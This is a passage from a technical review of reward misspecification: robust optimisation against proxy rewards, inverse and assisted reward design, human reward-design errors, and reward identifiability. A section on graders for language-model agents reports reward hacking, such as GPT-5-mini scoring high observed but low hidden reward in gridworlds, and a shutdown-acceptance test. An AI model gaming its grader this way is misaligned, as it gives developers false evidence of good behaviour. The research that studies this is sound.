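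$$\mathcal{R} = \big\{R : \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[R]=0,\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[R^2]=1,\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[R\,\tilde R]=r\big\}.$$

Liu and colleagues find the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter way to see the answer. Every reward in the set has the form $r\tilde R + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,U$, where $U$ has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. Only $U$ is free. The worst $U$ is low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy, apart from the part of that shift that the proxy itself accounts for. The agent's problem becomes

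$$\max_\pi\; r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R]^2}.$$

This resembles ORPO, but it penalizes a policy less when departing from the reference policy earns proxy reward. It is also the exact minimum over the set, so no valid guarantee based on the same information can be higher. For example, if $r = 0.5$, the policy's average proxy reward is 1 and its divergence is 2, then the policy is guaranteed to do at most 0.37 standard deviations worse than the reference policy. The bound that Laidlaw and colleagues prove gives 0.45.

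Liu and colleagues compared their method, Max-Min, with ORPO in the five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues had used:

- In Traffic, self-driving cars merge into human traffic. The proxy rewards speed where the true reward depends on commute time.
- In Pandemic, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- In Glucose, it gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy measures the cost of treatment, and the true reward measures health.
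- In Tomato, a gridworld robot waters plants, and the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a language model learns from a small reward model, and a much larger one stands in for the true reward.

All the scores below are relative to the reference policy, which has a score of zero.

| Environment | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min |
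|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −63 | −1.0 | 1.3 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −1.7 | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Tomato | −1.5 | −1.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| RLHF | −1.8 | −0.1 | 8.3 | 5.4 |

Max-Min had a better worst case than ORPO in every environment, by a very large margin in Traffic and Pandemic, but its true reward was lower in three of the five. Part of the gain came from better training of a neural network that both methods use to estimate how much more often the new policy visits a state than the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO code barely trained this network. When they trained it properly, ORPO's worst case in Glucose improved from −27.5 to −8.8.

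All five worst cases for Max-Min are still negative. An agent that copied the reference policy would have a worst case of zero, so the trained policies are not optimal for the objective they were trained on. They earned more true reward than the reference policy in every environment, but the theory didn't guarantee this.

A second version assumes that the reward is linear in known features, with weights of zero or more, which leaves fewer rewards to guard against. Its guarantee depended on knowing which features matter. If the true reward used only the proxy's features, the worst case was positive, at 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. With the true reward's own features, some of which the proxy lacked, the worst case fell to −0.12 in Traffic and −0.17 in Pandemic.

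The results also depend on the assumed correlation, $r$. Liu and colleagues trained Max-Min with nine values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the value with the best worst-case return in each environment. In Traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy that earned more true reward than the reference policy. In Pandemic, only values of 0.7 and above did. Choosing $r$ by worst-case return is questionable because a higher $r$ usually shrinks the set of rewards, which improves the worst case by assumption. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose $r$, and suggest estimating it from a sample of states whose true reward someone supplies.

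### States the reference policy never visits

If the reference policy never visits a state, the correlation doesn't constrain the reward there. The worst-case reward then has no lower limit, so in theory the agent should never enter such a state. IRD treats lava similarly, but it relies on a prior, which this method lacks.

In practice, the agent sometimes enters unvisited states anyway, because the network has to estimate a ratio that should be infinite. Liu and colleagues exclude these visits from the worst-case scores and report the time spent on them separately. In Traffic, the ORPO policy spent about 0.04% of its time in unvisited states, and they detected no such visits by the Max-Min policy. In Pandemic and Glucose, they detected none for any method, but suspect that the network missed rare events.

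In Tomato, the comparison depends on both how much time the robot spends in unfamiliar states and how bad those states could be. ORPO with a properly trained network had a worst case of −1.09 in familiar states and spent 0.0031% of its time in unfamiliar ones. Max-Min had a worst case of −1.37 in familiar states and spent 0.0010% of its time in unfamiliar ones. Max-Min therefore has the better overall worst case only if an unfamiliar state could be more than about 13,000 standard deviations worse than average. That seems unlikely for a robot that waters tomatoes, but perhaps not for one that could fall into lava.

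### What several proxies would change

Liu and colleagues use one fixed proxy. They suggest that an agent could instead train on many proxies with different levels of correlation and maximise its average performance across them, but note that this would be resource-intensive and that suitable proxies are difficult to generate. A more basic problem is that the return is linear in the reward, so the average performance over a fixed set of proxies equals the performance on their average. The agent would again be planning with a mean, and the spread of the proxies would have no effect.

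With two proxies from a designer, the agent could consider only rewards that are correlated with both. Suppose both proxies have correlation $r$ with the true reward under the same reference policy, and correlation $\rho$ with each other. A little algebra shows that such a reward exists only if

$$r^2 \le \frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

If two proxies each have a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward, as the agent assumes, they must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. A lower value would prove that the assumption is wrong for at least one of them.

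Until the proxies reach that limit, more disagreement between them makes the agent more confident. The two proxies leave a share $1 - 2r^2/(1+\rho)$ of the reward's variance undetermined. With $r = 0.6$, this share is 64% if the proxies are identical, 28% if they are uncorrelated, and zero at $\rho = -0.28$. At that point, the only reward left is an equal compromise between two proxies that conflict more than they agree. The product rule gave high confidence to pasta for the same reason.

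Alternatively, the agent could consider every reward that is correlated with at least one proxy. It would then compute the worst case for each proxy and maximise the lower of the two. This is closer to a linear pool, since it still protects the agent if one proxy is wrong.

Proxies from different environments add another complication, because each has its own reference policy. If the kitchen policy and the living-room policy never visit the same states, and the reward can take any value in any state, some reward function will satisfy both correlations however much the proxies disagree. There is then no conflict to detect, but nothing the agent learns in the kitchen helps it in the living room. The rewards would need shared features, as in the linear version, for the agent to use what it learns in one room in the other.

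## Whether a proxy is right in its own environment

All the rules that use IRD likelihoods assume that a proxy produces nearly the intended behaviour in the environment the designer wrote it for. The product rule depends most on this assumption. In the two-yard example, suppose grass really costs 3 and the shortcut in yard B was the designer's mistake. That one wrong proxy cuts the probability of the true cost to 0.4%. The designer would have to write five correct proxies for yards like A before the product rule ranked a cost of 3 first. Two would be enough for the local-reward model or an equal linear pool to rank it first.

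Ratner and colleagues assume that each proxy leads to the trajectory with the highest true reward in its environment, although their likelihood is less strict. Their studies with people can't test this assumption, because participants had a target trajectory to copy. The experimenters provided it so that differing ideas of success wouldn't affect the results, and they list it as a limitation. A real designer has no target trajectory, so she may approve behaviour with a fault she hasn't noticed.

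### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, came closer to testing the assumption. They asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, to design a reward for a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants had an hour to train agents and chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

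The participants knew the objective exactly and had no target behaviour to copy. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants wrote something more complicated.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as long as any policy could. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) passed with them in opposite corners.

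One participant's reward gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. This reward works in the easier layout, but in the harder one the best policy under it is to stay hungry beside the water and collect 0.5 on most steps. In the easiest layout of the smaller of the two grids, food and water are 3 steps apart, so the agent has about a 73% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again. In the hardest layout they are 9 steps apart, and the chance falls to about 39%.

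A reward that works in one layout and fails in another fits IRD's assumptions, and Booth and colleagues cite this result as support for treating designed rewards as observations. The 5 rewards out of 30 that failed even in the easiest layout are more of a problem for IRD. If proxies failed independently at that rate, all five proxies in a set would be right only about 40% of the time. This estimate is rough, since the data are compatible with a true failure rate between about 7% and 34%. The layout also changed at random whenever a participant trained a new agent, and the task was to find a single reward that worked in every layout. A designer working on one layout would probably do better.

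The main error was to rate how good each state is without considering how reward accumulates over time. Of the participants, 83% described their approach in roughly this way, and only 30% mentioned accumulation. One participant gave the best state a reward of 1, the worst −1, hungry but not thirsty 0.3, and thirsty but not hungry −0.35. The best policy for this reward is to drink forever, so an IRD agent would conclude that she probably wanted an agent that does this.

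A designer with this habit will repeat it in every environment, so her errors won't be independent, and tests for conflict can miss them. Booth and colleagues suggest extending IRD with a model of such systematic errors.

### What the designer saw and what the agent computes

In a study by Booth and colleagues, 22 participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had overfitted that reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. A reward counted as overfitted if the same participant had tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward that led a standard algorithm to keep the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, then submitted one that led the same algorithm to keep it fed for only 0.2.

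The definition makes it fairly easy to count as overfitting, though. "Clearly better" meant a difference of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of only 4 of the 200 steps in each episode. Each participant also had several chances to meet the definition, because participants tried about four rewards on average and the comparison was made with three algorithms.

Computer experiments in the same paper support the general finding. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, then repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates. The rankings had correlations of 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

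IRD can go wrong even if the designer judges behaviour perfectly. The agent computes the feature expectations $F(\tilde\theta, M)$ by planning with the proxy, but the designer approved what one particular learner did after limited training. If a good planner would behave differently from that learner, the agent wrongly assumes that she approved the planner's behaviour. The designer could avoid part of this problem by saving the trajectories she approved, so that the agent could use their feature totals directly. To compute the normaliser, the agent would still have to estimate what the same learner would have done with other proxies.

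### Designers who can't run their reward

A later study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), measured how well people judge a reward without seeing what it makes an agent do. It showed 11 practitioners an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories in the Hungry Thirsty environment and asked them to choose the better reward in each of several pairs. Unaided, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. They picked correctly 93% of the time when they also saw a score for how closely each reward reproduced the expert's ranking.

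In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. Participants saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preferences, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six participants also had an alignment score. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five participants without the score. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which means one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never. The groups are far too small to give a reliable rate, but most of the unaided designers clearly failed, after adjusting their weights about 50 times on average.

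These studies don't test whether designers recognise good behaviour, since no designer could watch an agent trained on their own weights. They suggest that much of a proxy's reliability comes from the designer running it. An agent should therefore not apply the IRD likelihood to a reward that the designer never ran, because that likelihood assumes she chose the reward for the behaviour it causes.

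Better tools might reduce the errors. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives reward terms from the designer's stated objectives, not from intermediate steps such as drinking, and narrows the region of acceptable weights using her answers to preference questions. An agent could use the whole region as evidence instead of a single proxy.

### Graders for language-model agents

Developers train and test language-model agents on many tasks, often with a separate grader for each, such as a set of unit tests for a programming task. We can treat each task as an environment and its grader as a proxy for what the developers want from the agent in general. An agent that multiplied the evidence from a thousand graders would then be relying on each one to be right in its own environment.

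Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such graders are easier to exploit than people often assume, because the program usually checks only the final result. A correct answer reached by guessing therefore gets the same score as one reached by sound reasoning. This is also a problem for IRD. If every passing solution gets the same score, optimising the grader doesn't determine which one the agent will write, so $F(\tilde\theta, M)$ depends on how the agent breaks ties.

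Audits of public benchmarks have found many faulty graders and task descriptions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark built from real software projects, are broken. The faulty tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for an older benchmark.

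Not all of these faults would mislead an IRD agent. For example, a test that accepts only solutions using a function name missing from the task description will reject many correct programs, which makes it a poor measure of ability. But the programs it accepts may still be good, in which case an agent that optimises it behaves well and IRD's assumption holds. The assumption fails if a bad program gets the highest score, which is more likely when a test is too lenient or checks the wrong thing. The 30% therefore does not estimate how often IRD's assumption would fail.

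A faulty benchmark test is also only indirect evidence about training rewards, because developers may train with different graders. Those graders could be better, since developers can remove problematic tasks, or worse, since fewer outsiders inspect them.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, show what can happen when the reward is wrong in the environment where the agent acts. They gave language models text versions of gridworlds in which the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden reward for the intended behaviour. In one, GPT-5-mini collected an observed reward of 28.1 but a hidden reward of 13.4. In another, its observed reward was 13.3 and its hidden reward was 3.4. Other researchers had made these rewards wrong on purpose, so the results don't show how often designers make such mistakes.

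In a test of whether agents accept being switched off, a version of the Qwen3 model earned a high hidden reward (41.3) but a slightly negative observed reward (−1.6). It walked into the interruption tile after mistaking it for an object to collect. A designer watching this would see the behaviour she wanted, even though her reward did not encourage it. An IRD agent that planned with that reward would predict different behaviour and misjudge what she had approved. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the observed reward, the gap between the two rewards widened, so behaviour that looks acceptable before training can get worse once an agent is trained to optimise the reward.

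### If the proxy does not depend on the environment

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models the designer without any training environment. She has a true reward $r^*$ over outcomes and conveys some information about it, from which the agent gets a proxy $\hat r$. The agent then learns about its environment $\rho^*$ and optimises the proxy there. The paper assumes

$$\hat r \perp \rho^* \mid r^*,$$

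which means that someone who knows the true reward learns nothing more about the proxy from the environment. Here $\rho^*$ is the environment in which the agent finally acts. This doesn't strictly contradict IRD, because a designer could fit her proxy closely to a training environment that has nothing to do with the final one.

The contradiction arises if we assume the same independence for the training environments. Each likelihood $P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i)$ then becomes $P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta)$, and if the proxies are also independent of each other given the true reward, the posterior is

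$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta).$$

The agent still multiplies the proxies' likelihoods, but those likelihoods no longer depend on the environments. A weight of −5 for lava would be equally strong evidence whether or not the yard had lava. Alice's zero for red-eye flights would suggest that she doesn't mind them. Differences between proxies would be noise in repeated measurements of the same weights, so it would make sense to average the proxies, as the Gaussian rule does. The agent could compute the posterior without solving any planning problems.

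This is a reasonable model of a designer who never runs her reward, like the participants in the Lunar Lander study. It fits Alice badly, because she added a penalty for stops only after the assistant chose a flight with one. Researchers could test the model by giving people the same objective but different environments. If the environments made no difference to the weights people wrote, IRD would be wrong to use the environment to interpret those weights.

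The paper also proves a lower bound on how much information a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\,D.$$

$p$ is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. $D$ measures how far the required level of safety exceeds the result of optimising an arbitrary reward. With a required value of 0.5 and an arbitrary-reward value of 0.01, $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A list of ten 8-bit weights has 80 bits, so the designer would have to write about 29,000 such lists.

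The factor $1/p$ is large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so she has to identify safe ones for many circumstances. When she writes a proxy for one known environment, she avoids this problem because she can ignore outcomes that can't happen there. That is a good argument for separate proxies, but the difficulty returns when the agent enters a new environment. The theorem also assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another. This is nearly the opposite of the linear case, where ten weights determine the reward of every outcome. The 29,000 lists therefore show how much depends on having the right features, and are not a forecast for problems where the designer has them.

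### Findings that would favour each rule

To choose between the rules, researchers would need a study in which people decide for themselves what the agent should do, write separate proxies for several environments, and return to some environments later without seeing their old settings. At the end, the researchers would show each participant all the resulting behaviours side by side and ask which ones she would change. Different results would favour different rules:

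| Finding | Rule it would favour |
|---|---|
| Mistakes are mostly small and unrelated between environments | Product rule |
| People carry over earlier settings and adjust them | A joint likelihood for the whole list of proxies |
| People repeat their choices on returning to an environment, and keep the conflicting behaviours when they see them together | Local-reward model |
| A few proxies are badly wrong, and nothing identifies which | Conservative rule |
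| The weights people write don't depend on the environment | A rule that uses the written weights, such as the Gaussian rule |

The existing studies fit the fourth row best, because some of the rewards in Hungry Thirsty were badly wrong even in the easiest layout. An agent can still multiply likelihoods if it adjusts them for this kind of error. Suppose each yard's proxy has a 17% chance, the failure rate in that layout, of being unrelated to what the designer wants, in which case she is equally likely to write either proxy. Multiplying the adjusted likelihoods for yards A and B gives a grass cost of 3 a probability of 31%, compared with 0.4% under the ordinary product rule and 37% under the linear pool. When proxies agree, the adjustment weakens the inference only a little. After two correct proxies for yards like A, the odds favoring a grass cost of 3 over 1.5 are 7 to 1, instead of about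 11 to 1.

This protects the agent against occasional wrong proxies. It helps much less when a designer rates states in every environment, because all her proxies can then share the same error, and both multiplying and pooling would preserve it. For such a designer, the agent needs a different likelihood, one that predicts which rewards she would write.

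## Choosing a further environment to resolve a conflict

The proxies for yards A and B can't show whether the penalty for a grass cell is equivalent to 0.5 steps or 3, because either value means that the designer made one bad mistake. A proxy for another yard could show which value is right, but which yard would be worth her time depends on the combination rule.

Suppose the agent can ask for a proxy in one of two new yards. In yard E, the shortcut saves six steps and crosses six grass cells, so going around is better if a grass cell costs more than 1 step. In yard F, the shortcut saves nine steps and crosses four grass cells, so going around is better only if a grass cell costs more than 2.25 steps. A proxy for yard E would separate the lowest of the three possible costs from the other two, and a proxy for yard F would separate the highest.

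The usual way to score a candidate environment is by its expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects the designer's answer to reduce the entropy of its belief. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. With $\beta = 1$ and one proxy per route, as before, the gains are:

| Rule | Gain from E | Gain from F | Probability of a cost of 3 now | The same, if she sends the robot around in F |
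|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Local-reward model | 0.46 | 0.39 | 27% | 80% |
| Equal linear pool | 0.82 | 0.79 | 37% | 98% |

All three rules favour yard E, but an agent that uses the product rule sees almost no point in ever testing F, because it has practically ruled out the cost that F would reveal. Suppose grass really costs 3. The designer will then almost certainly send the robot around the grass in E. After that, a cost of 1.5 has a probability of 93% under the product rule, and F is still worth only 0.04 bits, compared with 0.67 bits under the linear pool. An agent that has multiplied conflicting evidence is therefore also unlikely to ask for the environment that would expose its error, even though two proxies for yards like F would be enough to raise the probability of a cost of 3 to 79%.

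### Assisted Reward Design

He and Dragan turned this idea into a procedure called Assisted Reward Design, in which the agent proposes environments and the designer answers each one with a proxy. The goal is high true reward after deployment. The agent can't optimise that directly, because it doesn't know which environments it will meet, so it tries to identify the true reward instead. Each round has four steps:

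1. The agent updates its belief about the true reward from the designer's latest proxy. It starts from a uniform prior.
2. It draws 64 candidate environments at random from a large development set.
3. It estimates the expected information gain of each candidate.
4. It proposes the candidate with the highest gain, and the designer writes a new proxy.

If $D$ is the evidence so far and $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, the gain from a candidate environment $M$ is

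$$f(M) = \mathbb{H}[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta^*,\,\tilde\theta}\big[\mathbb{H}[\theta \mid D, \tilde\theta, M]\big].$$

To compute the second term, the agent assumes that some reward $\theta^*$ from its current belief is the true one, predicts the proxy $\tilde\theta$ that the designer would write for $M$, updates its belief on that proxy, and measures the remaining uncertainty. It then averages this uncertainty over the possible values of $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$.

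The designer could write many different proxies for each true reward. To avoid simulating them all, He and Dragan assume that the next proxy equals the true reward, and they report that this works well in practice. The agent then ignores the designer's mistakes when it predicts the next proxy, but still allows for them through $\beta$ when it updates. In yard F the assumption makes little difference, raising the gain under the linear pool from 0.79 to 0.80 bits.

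The agent represents its belief with 500 particles, each a complete list of reward weights. When the agent receives a proxy, it gives each particle an importance weight equal to the likelihood of that proxy given that particle's reward weights. It then draws 500 new particles in proportion to these importance weights. Particles that explain the proxy well get copied, and the others tend to disappear.

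In its basic form, such a filter can't bring back a reward that has no particles left, no matter how informative the environments of later proxies are. Under the product rule, a grass cost of 3 would get two of the 500 particles on average, and about one time in seven it would get none.

Planning takes most of the computing time, since the agent has to plan for each of the 500 particles in each of the 64 candidate environments, or 32,000 planning problems per round. The driving simulator solves about 158 of them per second in large batches, so a proposal takes around four minutes. Solving them one at a time, at 2.6 per second, would take about three and a half hours. He and Dragan note that such batching is not feasible for planning problems in general.

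The agent also looks only one environment ahead, although two environments could be informative together when neither is on its own. Amin and Singh give some reason to think this matters little. They study a learner that watches an error-free expert and always picks the environment with the largest guaranteed cut in the volume of rewards still consistent with the expert's behaviour. If the best possible strategy achieves some reduction with $n$ environments, this greedy learner gets within $\epsilon$ of that reduction with $n\ln(V/\epsilon)$ environments, where $V$ bounds the initial volume. For $n = 5$ and an $\epsilon$ of a thousandth of $V$, that is about 35 environments. The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to entropy or to designers who make mistakes.

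### A proxy for the new environment or for the whole set

The designer can respond to a proposed environment with a proxy reward for that environment alone (independent mode) or with a revised reward for every environment so far (joint mode). The agent then updates with the ordinary IRD likelihood in independent mode and the whole-set likelihood in joint mode.

Counting early environments again in every joint round can have a large effect, which He and Dragan do not discuss. Suppose the designer's first proxy favours a grass-averse true reward by 3.5 to 1, the next four environments contain no grass, and she keeps the same proxy throughout. Five joint updates then raise the odds above 500 to 1 without any new evidence about grass.

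The agent can become overconfident about the early environments, so when it considers a new environment that could correct an early mistake, it may expect to learn little from it. One remedy would be to update the original prior on only the latest joint proxy, but this would discard the information in earlier versions. A better likelihood would model each revision as a change to the previous proxy.

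### Driving tests

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane of a three-lane highway. Each environment contains two other cars, which drive straight ahead at constant speed, and two traffic cones. Changing their starting positions gives about 274,000 development environments and 91,000 deployment environments. The reward has six features:

- deviation from a target speed
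- steering and acceleration effort
- distance from the centre of the target lane
- closeness to other cars
- closeness to cones
- distance outside the road's edges

The experiments compared the information-gain method with two baselines. One proposes random environments, and the other proposes the most difficult ones, measuring difficulty as the sum of the inverse distances to each car and cone.

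In the first experiment, a program with a known true reward acted as the designer for nine rounds, from six starting environments. After each round, He and Dragan planned with the posterior mean in 500 deployment environments and measured the resulting regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. In both independent and joint mode, the method had lower regret than either baseline, and lower regret than following the designer's latest proxy literally (p < 0.05).

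The current proxies also did badly in the environments that He and Dragan's method proposed. They divided the regret in each proposed environment by the average regret in deployment, and their method had the highest ratio. The method finds such failures without searching for them, because it looks for environments where the designer's answer would be informative. If the plausible true rewards all produce the same behaviour in an environment, the agent learns nothing from the answer. An informative environment is therefore one where many of those rewards lead to a plan that scores badly under the others.

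Choosing the next environment by difficulty worked poorly because it tended to produce crowded roads repeatedly, which earlier proxies had usually handled already. One environment the method proposed instead was a road with only two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

The second experiment involved 14 robotics experts from the researchers' institution. They had ten minutes to get used to the features and then designed rewards over four rounds with each method, in varied order, for a total of 36 designs. Because the experts had their own preferences, there was no true reward from which to compute regret, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as those against colliding, leaving the road or braking too hard. Rewards designed with the information-gain method led to the fewest violations on average.

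The experts also watched and rated the car's behaviour under their current reward in each proposed environment. In several of the cases they rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the seven rules. In three of these, it narrowly avoided a collision. A search for rule violations, which He and Dragan say is common in industry, would have missed these three cases, which are useful to a designer deciding how much distance the car should keep.

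Neither experiment tested the method on a real conflict. The simulated designer had a single true reward and made random errors, and the study with experts did not examine whether their proxies were compatible. The results show that well-chosen environments improve a reward faster than random or difficult ones, but they don't show how the method performs when a designer repeats the same mistake or wants different things in different environments.

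### Information that doesn't affect decisions

Expected information gain treats all uncertainty about the reward as equally important, including uncertainty that could never change what the agent does. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who choose environments for demonstrations, use regret instead. They pick the environment where the agent's best plan under its current belief is expected to lose the most:

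$$\max_{M}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\text{best return under } \theta \text{ in } M - \text{return of } \pi \text{ under } \theta \text{ in } M\big].$$

The expression inside the maximum is the amount the agent would expect to save by learning the true reward before it acted. In yard F, this amount is 1.1 steps under the linear pool and about 0.01 under the product rule, so a regret-based agent that used the product rule would ignore F too.

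The two criteria rank environments differently when a mistake would matter more in one than in another. Suppose one environment would reveal whether the designer slightly prefers gravel to paving, and another whether she minds the robot passing close to a child. If the agent is equally unsure about both, it expects to gain about one bit of information from each. Under the regret criterion it chooses the second, because a mistake there would be worse. It also avoids environments in which every plan does equally badly, since choosing the wrong plan there makes no difference.

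### Better questions in the same environment

Building a new environment takes work, and sometimes the agent can learn more from the one it has. In Active Inverse Reward Design (AIRD), by Mindermann and colleagues, the training environment stays fixed and the agent limits which proxies the designer can choose from. A designer who can write any proxy mostly reveals the best behaviour in that environment. If she has to choose between two proxies that both lead to worse behaviour, she also reveals which of the worse behaviours she prefers.

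Alice's flights show why this helps. Once her assistant picks the \$7 nonstop flight, it learns nothing about red-eyes by asking her for another proxy. AIRD instead has her choose between two proxies that ignore stops. One leads to a \$6 flight and the other to an \$8 daytime flight, neither of which is her favourite. She prefers the \$8 flight, so the assistant learns that she dislikes red-eyes.

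Mindermann and colleagues use two types of query. A discrete query is a short list of complete proxies, from which the designer picks the one with the best behaviour. The agent builds the list greedily, adding whichever proxy increases the expected information gain most. In a feature query, the agent fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest, for example with a slider. The agent chooses which weights to leave free and what values to give the others, so that different slider settings lead to behaviours that differ in informative ways.

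They write the information gain in terms of the designer's answer $a$ to a query $q$:

$$\mathbb{H}[a \mid q, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb{H}[a \mid q, \theta]\big].$$

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about her answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew her true reward, because she sometimes answers at random. Without this subtraction, the agent would waste queries on pairs of proxies that she finds equally good.

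The tests used simulated designers in two domains, one with 100 flights described by 20 features and one with a 10 × 10 grid containing 20 objects to approach or avoid. When lists were chosen at random, small ones led to lower test regret than full IRD after as few as five queries, though larger ones did better on the first query. Selecting the lists actively helped much more, especially in later rounds, when a random query is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains. The greedy search did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random lists. Feature queries were effective even with one free weight at a time.

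Another test shows a risk in selecting environments or questions by entropy. The true reward was quadratic because it included interactions between features. When the agent allowed for quadratic rewards, it could learn them from queries about linear proxies. When it wrongly assumed a linear reward, its entropy fell but its test regret stayed high. The agent had become confident in the wrong answer, which would have counted as success under an entropy criterion.

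AIRD can't resolve the conflict between yards A and B by itself, because each yard has only two routes and the designer has already compared them. Asking her again is still worthwhile if she may have made a mistake. Under the local-reward model, it is also the most direct way to find out what she wants in B, since a new yard may have its own local cost. But if neither yard has lava, no question about A or B can reveal how she would treat it. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new environments for that purpose.

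### What two environments can identify

Theoretical work on demonstrations shows how much a second environment can in principle reveal about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an expert who is slightly random in a known way. She maximises reward plus a bonus for the entropy of her choices, so she sometimes takes each available action but takes better ones more often.

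Even if we know exactly how often this expert takes each action in each state of one environment, the reward remains ambiguous. Cao and colleagues prove that for any assignment of long-term values to states, some reward function makes her behaviour optimal and gives the states those values, which leaves one free number per state. The ambiguity arises because she may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and her choices in one environment reflect only the sum of the two.

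A made-up example shows how a second environment separates reward functions that explain the same behavior in the first. A visitor in a hallway can go home, which is worth 0, or enter a library. In the first building, the library's only exit leads to a café. Let $L$ be the reward for entering the library and $K$ the reward for reaching the café one step later, discounted by 0.9. For this kind of expert, with a bonus weight of 1, the log odds of entering equal the difference in value, $L + 0.9K$. She enters 88% of the time, so $L + 0.9K = 2$. She might therefore like only the library, only the café, or both.

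In the second building, the café is closed, so the log odds are just $L$. She now enters 73% of the time, so $L = 1$. Her choices in the two buildings together determine both rewards, with $K$ about 1.1.

Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, which makes no difference to behaviour, if the environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that adding a constant everywhere is the only change to the rewards that could be mistaken for a change in future values in both environments at once. Two experts in the same environment who discount the future at different rates can also be enough.

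*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rolland, Viano and colleagues, gives a rank test for the condition. Each of the $|S|$ states has an unknown value in each of the two environments, so there are $2|S|$ unknowns. Every action in every state gives one linear equation, because both environments must imply the same reward for it. The equations can never determine the reward's additive constant, but they identify the reward up to that constant if and only if they have rank $2|S| - 1$. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states, the rank was 35 every time, as required. The condition also held for a 100-state grid where the two environments differed only in how often the expert's moves failed to go as intended.

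### What no number of environments can identify

The same paper proves that some rewards stay ambiguous however many experts the learner watches. This happens if the state includes an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that changes regardless of what the expert does. The expert can't make it rain, so her behaviour won't reveal how much she likes rain itself. An unseen feature creates the same ambiguity when the learner infers a reward from proxies.

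The learner may not need to identify the reward fully. In a 400-state grid with wind, experts in four different wind conditions were enough to train an optimal agent for a new one, even though the reward was never fully identified. This works exactly when observing an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. The designer therefore doesn't need to test a candidate environment that would add no information, because every reward that remains plausible already leads to optimal behaviour in it.

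Knowing the reward's features also helps. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the equations had rank 552, short of the 799 needed for identification, because productivity in the model is exogenous. When the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of three given features, two environments were enough to identify it exactly. This result is encouraging for designed proxies, provided that the list of features is right.

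### How different the environments need to be

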